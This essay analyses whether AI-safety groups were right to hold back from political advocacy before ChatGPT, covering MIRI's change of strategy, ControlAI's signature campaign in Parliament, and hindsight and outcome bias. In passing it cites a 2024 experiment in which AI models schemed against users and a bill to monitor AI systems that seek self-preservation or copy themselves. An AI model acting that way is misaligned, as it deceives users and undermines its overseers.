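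Catastrophic risk was a small part of public concern about AI and data centers. According to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), voters worried most that data centers would raise electricity prices. Other objections concerned water, the environment and surveillance. In the Annenberg survey, people expected AI to do the most harm to privacy, children's safety online and jobs. The Reason article also noted that Democrats who focused their advertising on data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because their Republican opponents had turned against data centers too.

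The risk of extinction did come up in the campaign. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that the titans of Silicon Valley "dig bunkers for themselves" while warning that their own technology might end humanity. A few candidates backed by safety groups won, including Manny Rutinel, who beat Evans in Colorado. But Ossoff used the risk mostly as an argument against the billionaires, and Rutinel, a Democrat, ran in a year that favored his party.

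The backlash might slow AI anyway. The new governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on halting data center construction until the state passes a law on its effects, and Curi reports that nearly two-thirds of the American data center capacity planned for 2028 could face delays. Those delays would slow AI more than any safety bill has, for reasons that have little to do with safety. The slowdown could also end easily, because a company could satisfy many of the voters who oppose data centers by paying for its own power plant and saving water, without making its models any safer.

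The new Congress may want stricter rules, but a president who prefers light regulation can veto them. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (Sledge, The Intercept, 2026) suggests that the purpose may have been to buy the support of a few members of Congress, since a handful can sometimes block a bill even though they are too few to pass one.

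## How safety organizations revised their view of politics

Several people who kept out of politics before 2023 now think they misjudged it. Critics of restraint can cite them, but an organization may change its mind because the world has changed, which doesn't necessarily make its earlier choice a mistake. The most useful case is MIRI, which advised the White House against broad regulation in 2016 and called the resulting report "very promising". In 2024 it was asking governments to halt the development of advanced AI worldwide.

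### Why MIRI changed its strategy

For most of the 2010s MIRI's staff did technical research and spoke mainly to people who might help with it. They thought an international agreement to hold back AI would be so hard to get and enforce that solving the technical problem was the better hope.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It now wanted the major governments to agree to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to prepare an "off switch", the laws and technical controls needed to shut down a dangerous project later.

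MIRI said it changed its view of politics because its staff had lost hope that anyone would learn to make advanced AI safe in time, and because the public had taken their warnings better than they expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on *Time*'s website for a week. In late 2023 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Bourgon wrote that at the start of the year, MIRI wouldn't have predicted that much interest.

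MIRI began to lose hope in research well before ChatGPT. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research push it had started in 2017 had "largely failed". If that had been reason enough to try politics, MIRI could have started in 2021, but it spent two years looking for better plans, supporting some research on a smaller scale, debating with colleagues and writing up its views. So MIRI seems to have turned to politics in 2023 because the reception was friendlier by then.

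MIRI's surprise at that reception is weaker evidence for the critics than it first appears. Its staff may have underestimated the public for years, or they may have been right about the public until ChatGPT came out. Their own explanation fits the second possibility better, because they describe a shift during 2023 in what people would take seriously.

MIRI's restraint in 2021 and 2022 is harder to defend. It had just concluded that its main research wasn't working, which weakens the usual argument that outreach would have taken people away from valuable research. It also had enough money to spend between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 without needing a formal fundraiser after 2019. Two or three of its staff could have spent 2021 and 2022 learning how Congress works. Instead, MIRI began 2024 with a communications team of two, one of whom had handled communications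 largely alone since 2014.

MIRI remained pessimistic after the change. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan seemed even less likely to. Someone who thinks research is more likely to succeed could accept everything MIRI reported about 2023 and still put research first.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, came close to doing so in a footnote to the announcement. Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term but thought it was better at research. In Thiergart's view, officials and AI companies lacked well-grounded technical evidence and workable safety standards, rather than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Thiergart also expected more from influencing the companies than from regulation over the next one to three years. That doubt about quick regulation looks sound, since nearly three years later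 there is no international halt and the main American safety laws are two fairly mild state ones.

### The campaign to shut it down

In May 2024, MIRI's communications manager, Duleba (2024), rejected advice from several people that MIRI should be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window and save its credibility (*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*). Duleba argued that plenty of other groups were already being diplomatic, that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private, and that audiences can tell when someone is managing them. Most importantly, Duleba expected the usual bargaining to weaken any law until it was useless, unless legislators truly believed that AI could kill everyone, including their children.

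Most critics of restraint say that a different kind of advocacy from MIRI's was missing. Jason Green-Lowe's group, for example, wrote model bills, suggested edits to other people's bills and was glad to win small improvements. Someone who values whistleblower protection could have started bargaining for it in 2017. MIRI's approach requires officials to be frightened enough to stop an industry, which is much harder to imagine in 2017.

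MIRI left protests and demonstrations of dangerous AI to other groups. It hoped to reach national security advisers in particular, because some of them are used to thinking carefully about risk. It also wanted to depend less on Yudkowsky and was looking for another spokesperson. According to Stewart, who edits its newsletter, MIRI set up a team to work on the technical side of regulation, which started with two people and aimed to have five to eight by the end of 2024.

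In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, then consulted Soares on a bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. According to Sherman's office, the bill would authorize federal research grants and a program at the national standards agency to watch for AI systems that develop their own objectives, try to preserve themselves, or copy themselves.

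The bill is a real result, but it is far from what the book proposes. Sherman's office writes that no future pause is likely. It also emphasizes preventing AI from becoming "self-aware", although MIRI's argument has never depended on AI self-awareness. Soares told the White House in 2016 that the danger was a machine pursuing its programmed goals too well. So even a sympathetic legislator, with Soares's help, ended up with a somewhat different worry and proposed research and monitoring. MIRI could have asked for much the same in 2016, and in part it did.

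### Second thoughts elsewhere

People outside MIRI were reconsidering too. In a LessWrong discussion after ChatGPT's release, a writer who worked at OpenAI argued that the most pessimistic people in the community had been "far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT". The writer said that they and others had predicted this mistake, and thought the pessimists should be revising their views more than they were.

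Another participant admitted to having been generally pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021. They had believed that no development in AI would ever alarm people enough to break the feeling of business as usual, and now accepted that this was false. But they still thought governments might well do something disastrous. They also stood by their main objection from those years, that they hadn't known of any policies that seemed likely to help and that people seeking influence in government didn't seem to have any either.

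This admission is too narrow to prove the critics right. The admitted mistake was about whether people could become alarmed, which is a different question from whether they would have listened in 2018. Another commenter in the discussion said that most people accept the need for safety once they really believe in AGI, and that the hard part is getting them to believe in it. ChatGPT did much to convince them.

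In a late 2023 dialogue, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, habryka and OliviaJ disagreed about early restraint on advocacy. Habryka complained that for about five years, the people working on governance had been the loudest in telling everyone else not to discuss extinction in public. On his account, people stopped listening to that advice after the FTX scandal, and their letters and articles then influenced policy. He thought this could have happened at least a year earlier, and perhaps in 2015, when Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Demis Hassabis were all taking an interest in the subject.

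Habryka also offered a competing explanation, that everything depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4 and anyone who spoke up sooner would have been ridiculed. OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington, found this more plausible. OliviaJ had heard one secondhand anecdote about a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned existential risk. Akash Wasil's meetings with congressional staff suggest otherwise, but Wasil seldom raised loss of control first.

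A set of interviews from the same period gives a broader picture. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked 17 experts what big mistakes the community had made. The most common answers were:

- Nine thought it had relied too much on abstract theory.
- Eight thought it was too insular.
- Six criticized its messaging, some because it was too extreme and one because it was too timid.
- Five thought the founding of the leading AGI companies, which concern about safety had helped to bring about, was probably bad.

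Only three people said that the community had underestimated public outreach and government, and another three thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake. Jamie Bernardi, one of the first three, attributed the neglect of government to a general mistrust of governments and too little faith that people could solve coordination problems. Holly Elmore of PauseAI suspected that researchers had persuaded themselves that the work they enjoyed was the best way to save the world. Ben Cottier said that the community should have had clearer explanations and replies ready for when AI risk became mainstream.

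Three out of 17 interviewees is weak support for the critics, though the other 14 may not have raised the subject. The sample also left out MIRI, the organization that had changed its position most, because nobody there was available for an interview.

Discussion on LessWrong was also slow to change. A 2025 post there, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, asked why the forum still discussed government and public outreach so little, and cited MIRI's change of strategy as a reason to discuss them more.

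Opinion looked quite different by February 2026, when organizers asked people at a summit on existential risk which of 14 kinds of work most needed significantly more resources. Respondents could choose up to three. Advocacy ranked first, followed by policy and governance, and then by campaigns aimed at companies. Technical safety research ranked tenth, chosen by 15% of respondents.

Respondents who favored spending the next dollar on advocacy may have believed that research already had enough money, while still considering it more important overall. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers came from a fairly close-knit group. One critic guessed that the circle invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject, and complained that the organizers had recommended essays by some of its most prominent members. The survey is decent evidence that many leaders want more advocacy now,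 but not of what they think the community should have done in 2016.

### Soares's case for bluntness

The strongest case for speaking plainly is in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which Soares wrote in 2025, a few months before the book came out. He argues that if you seem embarrassed to say that AI might kill everyone, listeners will treat it as an embarrassing thing to believe.

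He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning anyone gave was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried about superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares also cites early readers' praise for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who privately liked it wouldn't say so publicly. This response is encouraging, but it also suggests that politicians still thought it risky to be blunt.

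Soares is less convincing about SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He had told friends drafting the bill to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one of them concluded that this advice was wrong because the bill was already slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance kept treating AI regulation as something that would help China or big companies. He asks why people who really thought everyone might die would propose annual reports.

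Soares concedes that Newsom's veto of the California bill fits both views. But Cruz and Vance had no vote on a state bill. The legislature passed it, and a blunter preamble wouldn't have answered Newsom's objection to its design. The bill also required much more than annual reports.

Other people told Soares that he was a truth-loving idealist trying to avoid a hard choice between honesty and effectiveness, and that elected officials were probably just saying what they knew their supporters wanted to hear. The second objection is reasonable, because a politician can agree at a private dinner without consequence, so a better test is whether politicians will publicly put their names to something.

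### Counting signatures in Parliament

ControlAI has tried this in Britain since late 2024. Its staff ask lawmakers for meetings, explain the risk of extinction, and ask them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that people had told the group no lawmaker would support such strong wording. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers the group had met had signed. ControlAI (2026) put the rate at about one in two.

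In 2026 lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. They chose the eight for variety, and all were well known and fairly successful. They counted 125 signatories to the campaign by 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff had done most of the work, starting with no contacts in Parliament.

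These are the comparisons that most resemble ControlAI's request. The monthly rates follow from the evaluators' totals.

| Campaign | Signatories | Time | Per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 lawmakers, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 7.8 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 |
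| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 |

The evaluators conclude that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed and had fewer advantages than the others. That is fair if all lawmakers are counted, but it recruited only about three MPs a month, well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. The evaluators' claim that it reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians also looks too high. It implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the Commons and Lords together, so they seem to have counted signatories from other legislatures but left those legislatures' other members out of the total.

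They also disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They recommend giving ControlAI more money. Still, the main result doesn't depend on their judgment, because the signatories have taken a public position.

The more serious criticism is that getting lawmakers to sign a statement is not the same as changing policy. The statement is partly a request that the government keep a promise it has already made, and it attributes the extinction warning to scientists and company heads. A lawmaker can therefore sign without personally predicting extinction, although the statement does say that superintelligence would compromise national security.

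By May 2026 the campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it, but the Commons had not yet considered it. The Big Ask, which had far more staff and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs, had a climate bill in the government's program within 18 months.

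ControlAI also has little access to the ministers who decide what the British government proposes. The evaluators found that ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Many of the industry meetings were probably routine. But backbenchers can rarely pass a law that ministers oppose, and the evaluators don't know whether this support will lead to a law. ControlAI accepts that policy has not yet changed and called 2026 the year to change it.

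ControlAI's British subscribers sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, which the evaluators credit with five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Meetings produced one signature for every two held. The emails may have made some of the meetings easier to get, but most of the success came from a few people talking privately to lawmakers. The community could have tried this without a mass movement, since it required very little public support.

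### What this can show about 2016

Whether advocacy would have worked in 2016 depends on what advocates could have said then. García Martínez advises against opening with an unsupported claim that AI could cause extinction, because a policy adviser from a small organization lacks the authority to defend it. The pitch instead starts with the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Lawmakers read the list of signatories, sometimes with surprise, and then want to know why the people building AI are worried.

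An advocate in 2016 had only the 2015 open letter and some alarming remarks by Hawking and Musk. ControlAI could also cite newer evidence, including a 2024 experiment in which AI models schemed against their users, an international scientific report and a 2025 speech in which Britain's technology secretary warned about losing control of AI. Even so, a common difficulty was that people had tried ChatGPT and weren't impressed, including one staffer who thought it was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones".

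Other parts of the method don't depend on ChatGPT and would have worked as well then as now. García Martínez found that most lawmakers have only a few staff, who are busy with constituents' problems and have no time to study AI. They liked being able to ask basic questions and didn't mind repeated emails. An advocate in 2016 could probably have gotten many of the same meetings, but far fewer signatures.

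Even a smaller group of lawmakers might have been useful. At a tenth of ControlAI's rate, three people would have recruited about a dozen in 16 months. Some of those would have left Parliament before ChatGPT arrived, since Britain held general elections in 2017 and 2019. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the evaluators' comparisons, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. Members of the Lords don't face elections, so anyone preparing for an opportunity that might be years away would have done better to recruit them.

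A single ControlAI employee in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and a series of parliamentary hearings followed. This suggests that the method works in more than one country, but Canadian lawmakers had also seen ChatGPT by then, so it doesn't show whether the method would have worked earlier.

Soares's friend who worked on SB 1047 was surprised by how many people endorsed the book, but notes that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023. Its success in 2025 is even weaker evidence that it would have worked in 2016. But ControlAI's results do undermine the confidence of the people who said that no lawmaker would sign, because they gave that advice before anyone had tried.

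## Judging the choice by what could be known at the time

The people who told ControlAI that no lawmaker would sign were wrong, but that doesn't prove they reasoned badly. A doctor can choose the right treatment and the patient can still die. We should be just as careful in judging people who stayed out of politics in 2016, and people who campaigned in 2023 and lost much of what they had won. Psychologists have described two biases that make such choices hard to judge fairly afterward.

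### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once you know how something turned out, to think it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff measured it in experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

He gave students in Israel a short account of an unfamiliar event and four ways it might have ended. One account described Britain's campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. Some students read only the account. The rest also read a final sentence that presented one of the four endings as true, and different groups got different endings. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account.

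Students who hadn't read an ending gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Across several events and groups of students, telling students an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The estimated odds rose most for the endings that had seemed least likely beforehand.

Trying to ignore the ending barely helped. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the average effect was still 9.2 points. A third group guessed how uninformed students had answered, and the effect was 8.7 points. The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses seemed much more important to students who thought the British had won than to students who thought the Gurkhas had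 won.

The replication record is mixed, with one success (890 participants) and two failures listed in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies. But the evidence for hindsight bias doesn't depend on this one experiment. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), describes later studies that found the bias in many settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases. He is clearly attached to the idea, though he also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

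Fischhoff's students judged an outcome more likely when an extra sentence told them it had happened, and knowing about ChatGPT affects this debate in much the same way. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* called it "so obvious in retrospect" that public persuasion would matter. A commenter objected that the community had faced many possible futures and might have prepared for the wrong one. The writer agreed and added a note about hindsight to the top of the post.

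Small events from before ChatGPT seem more important in hindsight. Governor Hickenlooper's interest in Musk's 2017 speech now looks like a missed opportunity, but it would look like politeness about a fad if AI progress had stalled in 2019.

Hindsight can also favor the defenders of restraint, because later setbacks can make it seem that advocacy was always going to fail. Trump revoked Biden's order, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the industry raised $100 million for elections. Neither the revocation nor the veto was certain when the advocates began. The veto was one governor's decision, and a different president might well have kept the order.

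### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is a separate mistake: judging a decision by its result even when the odds are known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. His doctor went ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were identical.

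Seven of the eight students asked afterwards said outcomes shouldn't count, but all seven showed the bias. The study was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The ratings were 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the dispute about restraint. In it, a man chose $200 for certain over an 80% chance of $300, then learned what the gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

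Restraint meant declining a gamble, and nobody knows how it would have turned out. Critics tend to judge the decision against an imagined early law that worked, and defenders against an imagined fiasco.

Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when you don't know what the decision maker knew, and that it can teach you about the odds next time. The first point doesn't help much here, because people such as Karnofsky published their reasons. The second is more useful, since the friendly reception advocates got in 2023 should change what they expect from the next opportunity. It shouldn't change anyone's opinion of how well they reasoned in 2016.

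*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* suggests that reconstructing how things looked beforehand might reduce hindsight bias. The useful dates for judging restraint this way are 2016, 2020 and mid-2022.

### What people expected at three dates

In 2016, Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. He was only moderately confident in that figure, and highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He also thought such AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". Expert surveys disagreed with one another. The one the White House cited put human-level AI at about 2040, while Toby Walsh's put it in the 2060s or later.

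Karnofsky also made a political forecast. He expected that if transformative AI came very close, many people would be "intensely aware" of its benefits and risks and would work on both. Attention would then come by itself, which was a reason not to spend much on getting it in 2016. The forecast was fairly good, though he did not predict how suddenly the attention would arrive.

A few people thought harder about what would happen when worries about AI went mainstream. A former member of the Future of Humanity Institute recalls in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* that staff discussed the growing hostility between AI ethics and AI safety researchers in about 2019. The former member guessed that the hostility had a decent chance of exploding once that happened, and proposed sending people from each camp to the other's conferences and writing papers in the other camp's language.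 Nobody had time to do this, and the quarrel broke out four years later.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020. One commenter in the thread recalls that it surprised most people, who had generally expected AGI to take longer. Another had mostly ignored this kind of model until GPT-3 could learn a new task from very few examples and write passable code. Both abilities had seemed a long way off.

These are memories from 2023, not forecasts written down in 2020, and such memories are unreliable. In a study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Because people usually remember having more foresight than they did, those who say GPT-3 surprised them are more believable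 than those who say they foresaw everything.

GPT-3 gave people a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but it was weaker evidence about politics, because the general public hardly noticed it. One commenter in the thread thought it wasn't clear until ChatGPT that voters and regulators would care about AI well before AGI existed.

By mid-2022, some people did expect a surge of attention. The best-documented case is Dan Hendrycks, who moved to outreach that year, according to a comment in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*. The comment is almost certainly his, because another participant calls the writer "Dan H" and the writer speaks for the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks is the center's executive director, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*.

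Hendrycks had a more technical reason besides the anxious guests at a party. He thought Google would see language models as a mortal threat to its search engine once they scored well enough on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and scores seemed likely to reach that level in 2023. He ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk, wrote a paper explaining one danger to general readers, and decided to write a textbook.

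This is another recollection from 2023, and it makes the person recalling it look good. It doesn't rest on memory alone, though, because the competition took place in mid-2022. Another commenter had also expected for at least a couple of years that AI safety would go mainstream.

### When advocacy pays

A simple calculation shows why these beliefs matter. All the figures are invented for illustration, except where a source is named. Suppose a campaign costs 1 unit and success is worth 20. Whether or not it succeeds, there is a 20% chance of a backlash that costs 10. If *p* is the chance of success, the campaign is worth running when

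20*p* > 1 + 0.2 × 10

which means *p* must be above 3/20, or 15%.

That assumes the law will certainly matter. In 2016, advanced AI might have been a century away, so the law might not have mattered. Let *q* be the chance that advanced AI arrives soon enough for the campaign's effects to matter. The expected benefit of a law and the expected harm of a backlash are both multiplied by *q*, but the campaign still takes 1 unit. It is now worth running when *p* is above (1 + 2*q*)/(20*q*).

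Suppose advocates can also wait until it is clear whether advanced AI is coming soon, and campaign only if it is, with a 30% chance of success. That campaign would be worth 20 × 0.3 − 3 = 3 units. At the start, waiting is therefore worth 3*q*, and campaigning immediately is the better choice only if it is worth more.

| Date | *q* | Chance of success needed to beat doing nothing | Chance of success needed to beat waiting |
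|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10% | 60% | 75% |
| 2020 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Mid-2022 | 50% | 20% | 35% |

The 10% is Karnofsky's lower estimate, and the other two values of *q* only represent growing confidence. With these numbers, a campaign for a serious law made little sense in 2016, because it needed a 60% chance of success, which nobody could have expected. By mid-2022 an immediate campaign needed only a slightly better chance of success than a later one, 35% compared with 30%. If Green-Lowe is right that support takes years to build, starting early would have provided that margin.

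Someone who thought in 2016 that advanced AI was more likely than not to arrive within 20 years should have used the bottom row. The calculation shows only which choices were consistent with a person's beliefs, not which beliefs were right.

### Preparing for an unlikely opening

Critics reasonably reply that people who thought AI might kill everyone should have prepared for a sudden political opening, even if the chance of one was small.

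Part of the answer is that fewer people thought extinction was likely than the reply assumes. Karnofsky's rough impression in 2016 was that a catastrophic accident did "not have a high overall likelihood", though he expected to learn more and perhaps change his mind. In 2023 a commenter who knew many AI policy people in Washington reported that they tended to put the chance of extinction between 0.5% and 10%, while people on LessWrong put it at 30% or more. The lower range is still alarming, but it leaves more reason to care about what a policy does if humanity survives.

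High stakes may also change the calculation only modestly. Suppose success in the first version of the example were 100 times as valuable because it might prevent extinction. If a backlash can only waste money and damage reputations, the required chance of success falls from 15% to 0.15%, and almost any campaign is worth trying. But if a backlash could itself make extinction more likely, the harm it could do also rises 100-fold, and the required chance falls only to about 10%. The problem of sign uncertainty therefore remains even when the stakes are enormous.

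The reply is much stronger when it concerns preparation rather than campaigning. Waiting is valuable only if people are able to act later. Suppose that without preparation their later chance of success is 15% instead of 30%. The late campaign then only breaks even, so waiting is worth nothing. If drafting a few bills and getting to know some congressional staff takes 0.1 units and restores the 30%, then even with *q* at 10%, the gain is 0.1 × 20 × 0.15 = 0.3 units, or three times what the preparation takes.

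Preparing policy proposals could have been worthwhile in 2016 even for people who were right not to campaign. It would also have carried less risk of a backlash than campaigning, since companies seldom mobilize against unpublished proposals.

There are three objections to this:

- **Plans go out of date.** If each update cost as much as the original, the original and two updates would use up the whole gain. That favors preparations that age slowly, such as a whistleblower bill or a friendship with a committee's staff, over rebuttals to this year's arguments.
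- **The opening might have taken another form.** A small group might have built AGI with little warning, leaving no opening in Congress to prepare for. If that was as likely as not, the gain halves to 0.15 units, which still covers the cost of preparing once but not of updating the plan. After GPT-3, which needed a great deal of money and computing power, the small-group scenario was harder to believe.
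- **Nobody was free to do it.** The former member of the Future of Humanity Institute still thinks, with hindsight, that the staff's other projects were better uses of their time than trying to heal the quarrel with AI ethics researchers. Even so, funders could have hired somebody else. One commenter thought a large donor should have spent up to $1 million several years earlier on five to ten accessible books about AI and biological risks.

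### Bad decisions and bad luck

Given what could be known in 2016, declining to campaign for binding laws was reasonable. Advanced AI seemed distant to many experts, a campaign would probably have failed, and Karnofsky had reason to expect that people would listen later. Few people would be criticizing the choice if ChatGPT had arrived in 2036.

The lack of contingency plans is harder to excuse, because people had recognized the need for them. In the same 2016 post, Karnofsky wanted institutions with policy expertise to consider different scenarios for transformative AI, work out how governments should respond in each, and look for signs that one was becoming more likely. His foundation later paid for policy research. But a participant in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* recalls no discussion of what to do if the Overton window suddenly shifted, and another quotes a skilled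 forecaster's complaint that the wider community doesn't "actually do scenario analysis". A few people working part-time could have done this analysis in any year after 2016.

GPT-3 should have prompted a review of the decision to hold back from policy advocacy. It made advanced AI seem closer and made it more likely that large companies, which governments can regulate, would build it. One commenter blames bad timing, since the pandemic had left people distracted and disoriented. That is a fair excuse for not reviewing the decision in 2020, but a weak one for still not having done so by the spring of 2022.

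The community also discouraged some of the people who tried to prepare. An organizer of the 2022 writing competition says it was very controversial on LessWrong because it seemed too much like advocacy, and that norms against advocacy had a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to do that work. The head of a volunteer project explaining AI safety to newcomers recalls that the community's thinkers sometimes actively discouraged broad outreach. Doubting that outreach will work is reasonable, but by discouraging others from testing it, the doubters took longer to find out whether they were right.

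Hendrycks deserves credit for acting on his forecast, but outcome bias can make his judgment look better than it was, too. A party and a guess about Google were weak evidence, and the people who wrongly bet on a surge in some other year are easily forgotten. His bet was sensible mainly because it risked little, since a textbook and some explanatory papers would have been useful even if the surge had come in 2025. His experience also shows how long preparation takes. The organizers thought nearly all the competition entries were poor, and a general overview of AI risks he had started the winter before wasn't ready by the spring of 2023.

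The advocates of 2023 should also be judged by what they could have known at the time. They put much of their effort into Biden's executive order, which proved fragile. But Congress wasn't about to pass a reporting rule that October, so the realistic alternative was no rule. Helping to write the order was a sound decision that turned out badly. It would have been a mistake only if they could have gotten a statute with the same effort.
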